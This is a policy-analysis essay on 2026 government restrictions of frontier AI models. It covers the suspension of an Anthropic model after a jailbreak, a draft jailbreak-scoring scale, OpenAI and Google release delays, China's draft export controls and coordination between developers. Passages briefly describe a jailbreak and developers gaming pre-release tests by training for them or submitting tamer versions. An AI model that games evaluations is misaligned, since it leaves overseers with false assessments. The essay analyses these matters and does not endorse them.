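The most concrete change was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A developer that has lost its best model for 19 days over one jailbreak will probably accept many false alarms to avoid another suspension. Those alarms mostly inconvenience programmers and defenders, who weren't part of the negotiations.

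Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, set up teams for joint research, and provide computing power for government tests. It also said it would work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

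It isn't clear how much of this the government demanded. Anthropic presents the promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, not as terms of a settlement. But it was negotiating to get its best product back on sale, so it was less free than usual in what it proposed.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak higher if it gives the user abilities that other tools don't, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into an attack, or is easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on new abilities and on the range of attacks. It might score high on ease, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A shared score would give officials a better basis for action than a phone call about a worrying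 demonstration. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit if it kept their models on sale, so its value depends on who does the scoring.

### How OpenAI and Google waited without an order

On the same day as Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and limited all of them to the roughly 20 approved customers at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected to making this the normal procedure because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. OpenAI agreed this time because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

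A developer can refuse a request more easily if nobody expects an order to follow. Suppose a suspension like Anthropic's would do a developer five times as much harm as a two-week delay. Refusing to delay then makes sense only if the chance of being suspended for it is below 20 per cent. In May, a developer could reasonably have thought the chance was much lower, but two weeks after the directive it would have been less sure. The directive against one developer therefore gave more force to officials' requests to others, although no law had changed.

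There was a clear reason to restrict Sol. By OpenAI's measurements, it rivalled Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing only about a third as much text. It also found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't manage a complete attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below its "Critical" level. The case for restricting Terra is weaker. OpenAI described it as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already available, at half the price, so restricting it probably did little more than keep attackers from getting similar capabilities for less money.

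OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days. If the first customers could fix half of their known flaws every two months, they would have fixed about 14 per cent in that time. The delay was less useful for giving defenders a head start than for testing safeguards, which OpenAI continued during the preview.

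Google went further by initially limiting Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity organisations. It announced the model on 30 September, a day after its chief executive signed the voluntary White House Accord. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that a programme called Fairwind vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids sharing or reselling the model. Google was also giving the US government early access. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as writing that a safe release at this level "requires a phased approach".

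Google will release Gemini 4 Argon to the public only after it finishes testing with government agencies and its partners, and it has given no date, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. This looks like testing by agreement, since the reports mention no request to hold the model back. But because Google has publicly tied the launch to the end of government tests, it would find it awkward to launch while officials were still asking for more time, so it may have given them a good deal of influence over the date even without such a request.

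### Rules still in preparation

The administration finished the framework that the June order called for by early August but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order requires secrecy for the threshold and the tests, but not for the framework itself. Officials therefore chose to keep the framework private.

In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations should therefore be due around the beginning of February 2027.

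The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the group will coordinate investigations and lawsuits, advise on legislation, and work out how to prosecute crimes that involve AI. The task force has no power to approve releases, but developers might still become more careful if they expect prosecutors to examine what they did before a launch.

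CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center has gained no new powers with the name, and NIST's page on the center still lists voluntary agreements as its way of working with developers.

### Who has to wait

In the two-developer game, an order that binds only developer A favors developer B, unlike a rule that binds both. If both would otherwise have released early, A's payoff falls from 2 to 1, while B's rises from 2 to 4 because B has the market to itself. The public is better off, since it faces one early release instead of two. But B has a strong incentive to get A placed under an order, which it could do by finding a jailbreak in A's model and reporting it to officials.

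Some testing of competitors' models would be healthy, because rival developers are skilled and motivated to find problems. It would become harmful if developers looked for jailbreaks that would impress officials instead of ones that criminals could use, or stopped telling each other about the problems they found.

The two companies had similar delays. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off sale for 19 days, and OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13 days. Anthropic's suspension lasted more than a third of a typical lead, since leaders on Epoch AI's index have stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks. The delays were similar mostly by luck. If OpenAI had finished its model three weeks earlier, it might have launched before the directive made officials and companies more cautious, and then sold the model without competition from Fable 5 during the suspension.

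Other developers faced less control or none. Meta does not appear in the CAISI announcements of 2024 and May 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, and CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 only after its release.

Fortune (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the August framework, while much of the rest of the industry doesn't know which models it covers or who counts as a trusted partner. A small American developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it can't plan a launch around a threshold it isn't allowed to see. A large company with former officials on its staff and weekly calls to Washington can better estimate where the threshold is.

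### Whether good relations pay

The order applied to Anthropic, the developer with the worst relations with the administration. Anthropic had wanted limits on how the military used its models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before. On 5 June, a week before the export directive, another directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic complained that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results as the jailbroken Fable 5 but faced no export control.

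This suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it. If officials had been equally likely to act against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, there was a one in three chance they would pick Anthropic. Even if a biased government was certain to pick Anthropic, the order would only triple the odds that officials were biased. Officials also had a specific report about Fable 5, and they restricted OpenAI's next model too. They lifted the ban in under three weeks, while the dispute with the Pentagon was still going on.

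Personal relations seem to have affected the negotiations. Wingrove and Metz's sources said Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Who attends the meeting should matter less in a process with published criteria.

Chatham House criticises the policy as volatile and ad hoc, and argues that its unpredictability confuses markets and weakens international cooperation. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, refers readers to a legal analysis whose title describes the approach as "AI Governance by Phone Call". Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law that sets out a transparent procedure, based on technical facts, that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such a law would also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, because it would burden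 competitors that have not yet received an order.

Giving officials discretion has some benefits. A law written in 2025 might have limited the size of models and overlooked jailbreaks, whereas officials who can negotiate with developers can respond to a new danger within days. Developers also have a reason to show officials their models early if doing so makes a sudden ban less likely, and this can improve safety even when their motive is to stay on good terms. But a developer can also stay on good terms in ways unrelated to safety, such as accepting whatever the military wants to do with its models.

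The government's choice of customers can distort competition too. When officials help decide which 20 organisations get a model first, those organisations can use it to find flaws or write software before their competitors can. Large American companies are the most likely to be chosen, because officials already know them.

### Launching before a rule arrives

A developer that expects a new rule may rush to launch before it takes effect. Suppose a mandatory 30-day government preview is about to take effect, and a developer expects to finish its own tests ten days after that date. If it completes the tests and then goes through the preview, it can launch 40 days after the rule starts. If it cuts its tests by 11 days, it can launch the day before the rule starts. Cutting 11 days of testing would therefore bring the launch forward by 41 days, compared with 11 days if there were no rule.

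The June order created only a weak incentive of this kind, because the preview is voluntary. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public before the agencies' 1 August deadline for designing the framework, but neither launch looks like an attempt to escape it. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the launch, and OpenAI accepted a delay it could legally have refused.

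The threat of a suspension might instead encourage developers to test for longer. With a suspension as short as Anthropic's, the effect is probably small. If two more weeks of testing lowered the chance of a 19-day suspension from 20 to 5 per cent, the developer would avoid about three days of lost sales on average but lose 14 by releasing later. Counting only lost sales days, the extra testing would be worthwhile only if the suspension lasted more than three months. Refunds and lost trust add to the damage from a suspension, especially for a company that has just filed to go public, as Anthropic had.

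Chatham House notes that most of this control affects launches without slowing development. The 12 June directive was a partial exception because, unlike voluntary previews, it interfered with Anthropic's internal use of its models by barring the company's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

To avoid a rush, a government could apply a new rule to every model still unreleased when the rule is announced, rather than when it takes effect. Developers would then gain nothing by cutting their tests after the announcement. They could still rush if they expected the announcement, and the Super Intelligence Force's February deadline gives them all a date to plan around.

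## How one country's restriction changes decisions in others

The American directive of June 2026 covered two models from one company, but it also affected customers, developers and governments abroad. A restriction like this can change their decisions in four ways.

| Effect | What happens abroad | What would show that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Another government restricts its own country's models | Officials cite the foreign restriction or copy its form, and had no such plan before |
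| Substitution | Users switch to an unrestricted foreign model | That model gains users faster than before, and keeps them once the restriction ends |
| Dependence | A state that could lose access builds or buys its own supply | The state commits money it had not already planned to spend |
| Bargaining | A state gives something in return for access | Access begins after a concession and would end without it |

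The same purchase can have different causes. A European ministry that switches to a Chinese model because the American one is unavailable is substituting one for the other. If it pays extra to run the Chinese model in its own data centre so that nobody can shut it off, it is responding to dependence. The effects can also weaken each other. If China copies an American restriction, foreign users have fewer Chinese models to switch to.

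### What China discussed in July and proposed in October

In early July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The report relies on three anonymous sources. China's commerce ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part.

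Two of the sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. One said officials had also discussed treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offences, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two said the scope was still undecided and that the limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect. Neither the ministry nor the companies responded to Reuters.

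On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The law firm Akin's analysis, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), reports that the core technology of a large model, such as its weights and source code, would need an export licence if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the global top ten for certain capabilities. Models trained on what China calls "important data" would also need a licence, and the draft would ban exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core data".

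The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models with at least two trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion, so the parameter limit would probably cover most of its future flagship models. The top-ten test ranks models against each other, so a model could fall outside it if enough competitors overtook it.

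The consultation ended on 15 November. In early December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register before they transfer any listed technology, even under deals that had already begun. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) stresses that registering an export is different from obtaining a licence for it, and says the duty to register covers giving foreigners permission to use a model's weights.

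The draft treats the same restricted model differently depending on how it reaches a foreign customer:

| How the customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| From the developer's own servers abroad | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
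| As weights to run on the customer's machines | An export that needs a licence |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |

The effect on developers who want to publish new weights is less clear. The ministry has promised to clear open-source technology immediately once the developer files its papers, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Even if licences were automatic, officials could learn from the applications which model a company was about to publish. If they could also refuse a licence, they could stop a publication without changing the law.

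### Whether China was imitating the United States

The talks took place in the weeks around the June directive. Two of the sources told Reuters that Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, so American models evidently influenced the talks.

The draft also resembles an earlier American rule, which had the same computing threshold. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but not on published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. China's commerce ministry had called it a misuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025), but proposed its own draft less than two years later.

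China's draft is much less like the June directive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators described the directive as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The draft would control transfers of the technology behind such models, but not access to running ones. Washington had also lifted the directive more than three months before the draft appeared, so Beijing wasn't simply matching a restriction still in force.

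China also had its own reasons. In April, the state ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In May, before the directive, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts proposed letting developers release basic open-source tools after a simple filing, requiring security reviews for more advanced ones, and keeping the most sensitive models private or inside China. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-media outlet Global Times, cites analysts who say that China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it, and so needs to stop core technologies from leaking abroad.

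Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks China will have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports his view that Beijing is now in the position Washington was in a few months earlier. Two governments worried about similar models might reach similar rules even if neither copied the other. The evidence that American influence shaped the form of China's proposal is stronger than the evidence that China would have done nothing without the directive.

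### Where users went when Fable 5 was off

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 one day after Fable 5 went offline. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that businesses were reconsidering their dependence on American technology and that Zhipu's share price had risen. The rise reflects investors' expectations about customers and does not show whether customers switched.

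Many people who lost access to Fable 5 during its 19-day suspension switched to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment, because every customer lost the model regardless of what they wanted. The study compares how often Fable 5 users and people who used Opus 4.8 throughout got their code accepted into software projects. Its main finding is that higher-scoring models did not get more work done. If a developer's second-best model is nearly as useful for everyday work, its customers have little reason to leave during a short suspension.

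The study covers only Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it can't show how many people left for a Chinese model. Customers also had Fable 5 for only three days before it became unavailable, too little time for many of them to come to rely on it. A model that companies had used for a year would be a better test.

Use of Chinese models was already growing quickly. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many companies. Qubit's *Megváltozott, hogy mire használjuk az AI-t, és az új helyzet Kínának kedvez* (2026) reports that over the year to early July, the American share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 73 to 33 per cent while the Chinese share rose from 17 to 47 per cent. At that average rate, the Chinese share would have gained about 1.6 percentage points in 19 days without any suspension. Only a clearly larger gain in June would suggest that the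 directive caused developers to switch to Chinese models.

The South Korean outlet OhmyNews (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from about 2 trillion to more than 45 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Together with Qubit's percentages, this implies that traffic to American models grew about tenfold even as their share fell, while traffic to Chinese models grew about sixtyfold.

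Price explains much of the shift. OhmyNews reports that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI costs by making GLM-5.2 and a Kimi model the default for its engineers. Claude Opus, the most expensive of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, had a list price 139 times that of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest. Anthropic still received more than half of the money spent on the platform, though it accounted for only 12 to 13 per cent of the tokens. A restriction on Anthropic's best model therefore puts much more revenue at risk than the company's share of tokens suggests.

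Chinese models aren't always cheaper, though. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Kimi K3 had no clear economic advantage over other frontier models after accounting for its speed and token use.

A developer's own restrictions can also lead customers to leave. Alibaba banned employees from using Claude Code starting 10 July, after a programmer found that it contained code to detect users who were in China or linked to Chinese AI companies. Anthropic said it had added the code to stop rivals from training on its models' answers, and that it would remove it.

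### State policy on open weights

American policy favours open weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source and open-weight models, as well as the export of complete AI systems to allies. The government restricted several models in June 2026, but all of them ran on their developers' servers.

China had promoted open models abroad for longer and with more success. Its 2025 action plan called for cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries. In July 2026, an industry ministry official claimed that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The number of people using these models is unknown and surely far smaller, because a user or an automated system can download the same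 model many times.

Academic papers give a better picture of who relies on open models, at least in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at papers that used only one family of language models. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22 per cent of them, Google's Gemma in 1.9 per cent and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7 per cent. The figure for gpt-oss is low partly because it came out only in August 2025 and research takes months to publish. But Gemma had been available since February 2024, so American support for open models had not yet led many of these researchers to use American ones.

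China hosted the World AI Conference in the same month as the reports of closed-door talks. President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at the conference, and the chair's statement endorsed "responsible" international open-source communities. The October draft keeps part of that policy by exempting published weights, but it could also let officials slow the next publication.

The two countries' policies have moved closer together. Both governments want foreigners to build on their country's open models, and both now want some control over the strongest ones. Developers in either country can no longer assume that their government will let them decide alone whether to publish a model.

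### Building a supply that nobody else can switch off

*Sovereign by necessity?* points out that when customers reach a model over the internet, an administrative order can withdraw it without notice. Before the June directive, Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. A lawsuit might establish who was right, but it probably wouldn't have restored Fable 5 within 19 days.

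*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the directive strengthened the case for national AI projects. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a law to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier AI needs, alongside a strategy for open-source tools made in Europe.

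These plans are hard to attribute to the directive because large companies and the Commission need months to prepare such proposals, so most of the work probably came earlier. Latin America's Latam-GPT dates from February. Better evidence of the directive's effect would be a budget that grew after June, or a government contract that newly required a model to run on local machines.

Building on an open-weight Chinese model, as Singapore's national programme does with Qwen, is much cheaper than training a national model. A government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Washington or Beijing decides later, provided it has the hardware. But unless it can improve the model itself, a model that starts four months behind the best closed one will be 16 months behind after a year without new weights.

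China's October draft could therefore make Chinese models less dependable for the many countries that had treated them as insurance. *Sovereign by necessity?* warned in August that Beijing might change its policy if criminals used Chinese models against Chinese targets. Indian companies use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shivam notes that the draft wouldn't require them to stop using weights they already have, but could delay or complicate access to future ones.

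Buying from several countries reduces the risk of losing all access at once, and Europeans can also use Mistral AI's open models. If two suppliers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of withdrawing access in a given year, the chance that both do is 1 per cent. That chance is higher if one government tends to follow the other, which makes the second supplier a less reliable backup when the first withdraws.

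### Allied access and what it cost

Some allied bodies already had access to Mythos Preview before the directive, including UK AISI, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

The British arrangement comes closest to a trade, because Anthropic gets its model tested by government experts and Britain learns about the model early. UK AISI can't block a launch, which probably makes it easier for developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers over developers, and RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

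NATO's and the EU agency's access to Mythos is weak evidence of bargaining between states. No public account describes either of them conceding anything in return. Anthropic also had its own reasons to give them access, since an attack on either could affect many countries and the company gains from being useful to allied governments.

The June directive also showed that Anthropic can't guarantee foreign access to its models. On 8 July, more than a week after the controls ended, The Straits Times still described Mythos as available only to some trusted US organisations. Ending the controls allowed Anthropic to serve foreign users again but didn't require it to.

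European leaders could have raised the problem at the G7 summit in Evian, where they met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives. RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Anthropic made concessions before the controls ended, so the best-documented bargain of the summer was between a company and its own government.

A country can bargain with access to a model only while it keeps its lead. Suppose an ally values a model at 10 invented units a month and expects a free equivalent in four months. It would give up at most 40 for immediate access, but after three months of negotiation it would give up at most 10, because only one month of advantage would remain. It would give up more if early access let it repair software that would then stay safe. It would also give up more if it expected no free equivalent, so a Chinese restriction on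 such releases would strengthen Washington's position with its allies.

Beijing could use access in the same way. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) objected to American threats to sanction Chinese companies accused of training models on American models' answers. Beijing can still soften its draft, so it has something to offer in talks with Washington. We don't know whether it intended the draft for that purpose.

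### When a model launches in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold China has proposed. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, though they don't need its permission to launch. They must test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

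The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

A developer that has finished its tests and paperwork can therefore launch in Europe on the same day as elsewhere. If it hasn't, the act gives it a reason to launch in the United States first. But the fine alone doesn't justify a long wait. For a developer that earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU, the largest percentage fine equals 15 per cent of its yearly European revenue, or about 55 days of sales. A longer delay would cost more than the fine, even if the fine were certain. An order to withdraw the model could cost much more, so a developer that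 is unsure what the Commission wants may still wait.

The Commission could remove some of that uncertainty. RUSI points out that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. Without a definition, developers can't be sure how much access is enough or when they are ready.

The best-known European delays came before these duties applied, and developers or regulators connected them with other laws:

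- Google opened its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the whole EU until July, while Ireland's data protection regulator sought more information about privacy.
- Meta postponed its Meta AI assistant in the EU in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025.
- Apple kept its Apple Intelligence functions off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

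Comparing where and on which devices a product launches can help separate legal causes from commercial ones. Bard launched in about 180 countries but none in the EU, and a shortage of computers or translators is unlikely to explain that. Apple offered the same functions on Macs in the EU months before iPhones, and the competition law's special duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. This supports Apple's explanation, although Apple opposed the law and could have chosen to comply sooner.

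It is harder to tell why OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in the EU when it launched in December 2024. It was also unavailable in Britain and Switzerland, which EU law doesn't bind. Both countries have their own data protection laws, so legal caution, a shortage of computing power or both could explain the pattern.

In 2026, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US government order, and they waited 13 days for the public launch of GPT-5.6 because of a US government request. A European delay would suggest that the AI Act was the cause if a developer launched on time in Britain and Switzerland, held the model back only in the EU, and released it there after completing a specific duty under the act.

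### If A restricts its model and B does not

Suppose a developer in country A finishes a model, and A's government limits it to approved domestic users for a year. Country B's developer finishes an equally good model four months later and sells hosted access to anyone. Foreign customers would spend 100 a month on a model of this quality. Without the restriction, A's developer would have these customers to itself for four months and then share them equally with B's developer. The numbers are invented and leave out sales inside A and B.

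| Total foreign sales, A's developer / B's developer | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restricts | 300 / 0 | 500 / 100 | 800 / 400 |
| A restricts for the whole year | 0 / 0 | 0 / 200 | 0 / 800 |
| A restricts for four months | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 400 / 400 |
| Both restrict for the whole year | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

After three months, only A's approved users have gained. If they repair half of their remaining software flaws every two months, about 35 per cent are left. Foreign customers have no equal model to switch to, so they use older ones or go without. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, well within this stage, which is another reason it is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a long restriction.

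After six months, B's developer has sold 100 more than it would have without A's restriction. After a year it has sold 400 more, while A's developer has sold 800 less. The difference of 400 comes from the four months when nobody could sell foreign customers a model this good.

A could halve its developer's loss by ending the restriction when B's model appears. B's developer would then gain nothing from the restriction if customers were equally willing to buy from either developer. Whether A should do this depends on B's safeguards, because A's restriction still protects people if B's model has good filters but does little if B publishes the weights.

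The four-month lag might also grow if B's developer had been training on the answers of A's models and lost access to them. With a lag of six months, B would sell 600 over the year instead of 800. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that chip controls may slow the training of later rivals but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights it has already trained.

Suppose B restricts its model too. B gives up 800 in foreign sales if A restricts for the whole year, but only 400 if A reopens after four months. A's restriction therefore makes it more expensive for B to restrict, at least while B can serve the customers A has turned away. B might restrict anyway if it feared that criminals would use the model against its own hospitals and banks.

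If a third country needs ten months to catch up and then publishes its weights, A's defenders have ten months of protection instead of four. If they repair half the remaining flaws every two months, 3 per cent remain after ten months, compared with 25 per cent after four. At the much slower rate in Anthropic's open-source figures, 72 per cent would remain after ten months. Defenders in countries without approved access also have to wait ten months, even though their software may have the same flaws.

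B can also choose a middle option between restricting everything and publishing everything, which is to sell hosted access abroad and keep the weights at home. This would preserve most of the 800 in sales and its developer's control of the model. China's October draft would allow this because it leaves API access outside the controls. Chinese companies could then serve customers who had lost access to an American model, but those customers would again depend on servers that a foreign government could order a company to switch off.

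## What a coordinated release policy would require

If only one government restricts a model, its developers lose sales to developers abroad, and a developer that delays a release on its own loses sales to its rivals. These losses would be smaller if the others had to wait too. Coordination can range from passing on a warning to setting a common limit on how fast anyone builds stronger models. The more demanding forms need more members and closer inspection.

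### Five forms of coordination

| Form | Who has to join | What members must check | How a member could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Any two developers | That reports are complete | Keep back findings that embarrass it or help its products |
| Common tests before release | Developers of comparable models | That the tested model is the one on sale | Train for the test, or submit a tamer version |
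| Common thresholds for restricting access | Everyone who can reach the threshold, including publishers of open weights | Test scores and lists of users | Test half-heartedly, or approve almost anyone |
| Agreed waiting periods | Everyone who could launch an equal model during the wait | When each developer finished its model, and who uses it | Sell the model as a "trial", or declare it finished too early |
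| A joint limit on speed | Everyone with enough computing power to catch up | What the computers are training | Hide a training run, or label it safety research |

Sharing findings is useful even if only two companies do it, because a developer that hears about a new jailbreak can protect its own model against it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though few details are public.

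A common test doesn't oblige anybody to act on the result. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own evaluations on each other's models, but those models were already released, so the results came too late to change a launch. A common threshold adds an agreed consequence, such as limiting a model to vetted users if it scores above a certain level on a hacking test. A single developer can defeat the threshold by publishing the weights of a model that scores above it, so who joins matters much more for a threshold than for a test.

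The length of an agreed wait before release determines which developers have to take part. A developer three months behind can stay out of a one-month wait without undermining it, but will launch before the members do if the wait is six months. A limit on the speed of development has to cover every developer that could catch up, including those with nothing to launch yet. It is also the only kind of agreement that stops members from using a wait to build a stronger model.

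### The case for coordinating and the objections to it

The argument for an agreement to wait has three premises:

1. Rival developers would rather all wait than all release.
2. Each would wait if it expected the others to.
3. Each can find out whether the others are waiting.

If all three are true, the developers are in an assurance game with good information, and an agreement could last without penalties.

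Statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they would favour a pause if every rival paused are some evidence for the first premise. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, has suggested that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown. A leading developer may also want everyone to wait because waiting protects its position. A start-up with six months of cash may not survive a four-month delay, while a large company can live on revenue from its existing products. The leader keeps its lead if every developer must wait four months after finishing a model, but loses it if they all launch on the same day, so the rule a leader proposes offers some evidence of its motives.

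The second premise is harder to defend once "the others" includes developers in other countries. President Trump has long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But a developer outside the policy gains from a wait only if it can launch an equal model before the wait ends. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so one would usually catch up during a one-year wait but not a three-month one. China's proposed export curbs might slow some foreign launches, but they wouldn't restrict hosted access.

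Somebody has to see rivals' models before the public does to check that they are waiting. Evaluators, officials and approved partners would get early access, and some of them could use it for their own advantage. The problem is worse under an agreement than when one developer restricts its model, because customers without access can't buy an equivalent elsewhere. If the three best developers wait together, a bank with approved access can spend four months using a tool that no other bank can get. Members of the agreement could limit early users to testing, but then defenders would lose their head start in repairing software.

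Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that waiting would suit the developers. Waiting also deprives the public of the model's benefits. Suppose a model is worth 100 a month to its users, and releasing it untested would do harm worth 800. Each month of testing prevents half of the remaining harm, so the first four months prevent 400, 200, 100 and 50. The third month prevents only as much harm as users lose in benefits, and the fourth prevents less. Ending the wait when tests stop finding problems would avoid waiting too long, but a fixed date is much easier for rivals to check.

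### What developers agreed in 2026

July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which called for tools to slow automated AI research, was mainly about the third premise. This is a sensible place to start, because even a developer that wants a slowdown can't safely join one unless it can check on other developers.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, which it began to do in November. Evaluators are the only part of Amodei's proposal that a company can adopt alone. They don't slow anyone down, but they could later supply the information needed for a joint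 wait.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan summarises it, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
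- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Of the entries in the table, it comes closest to common tests, but it lets each company choose its own auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

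Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Better audits could even encourage developers to speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers keep the same speed. But they respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Writing the accord's four steps into law wouldn't limit developers' speed either.

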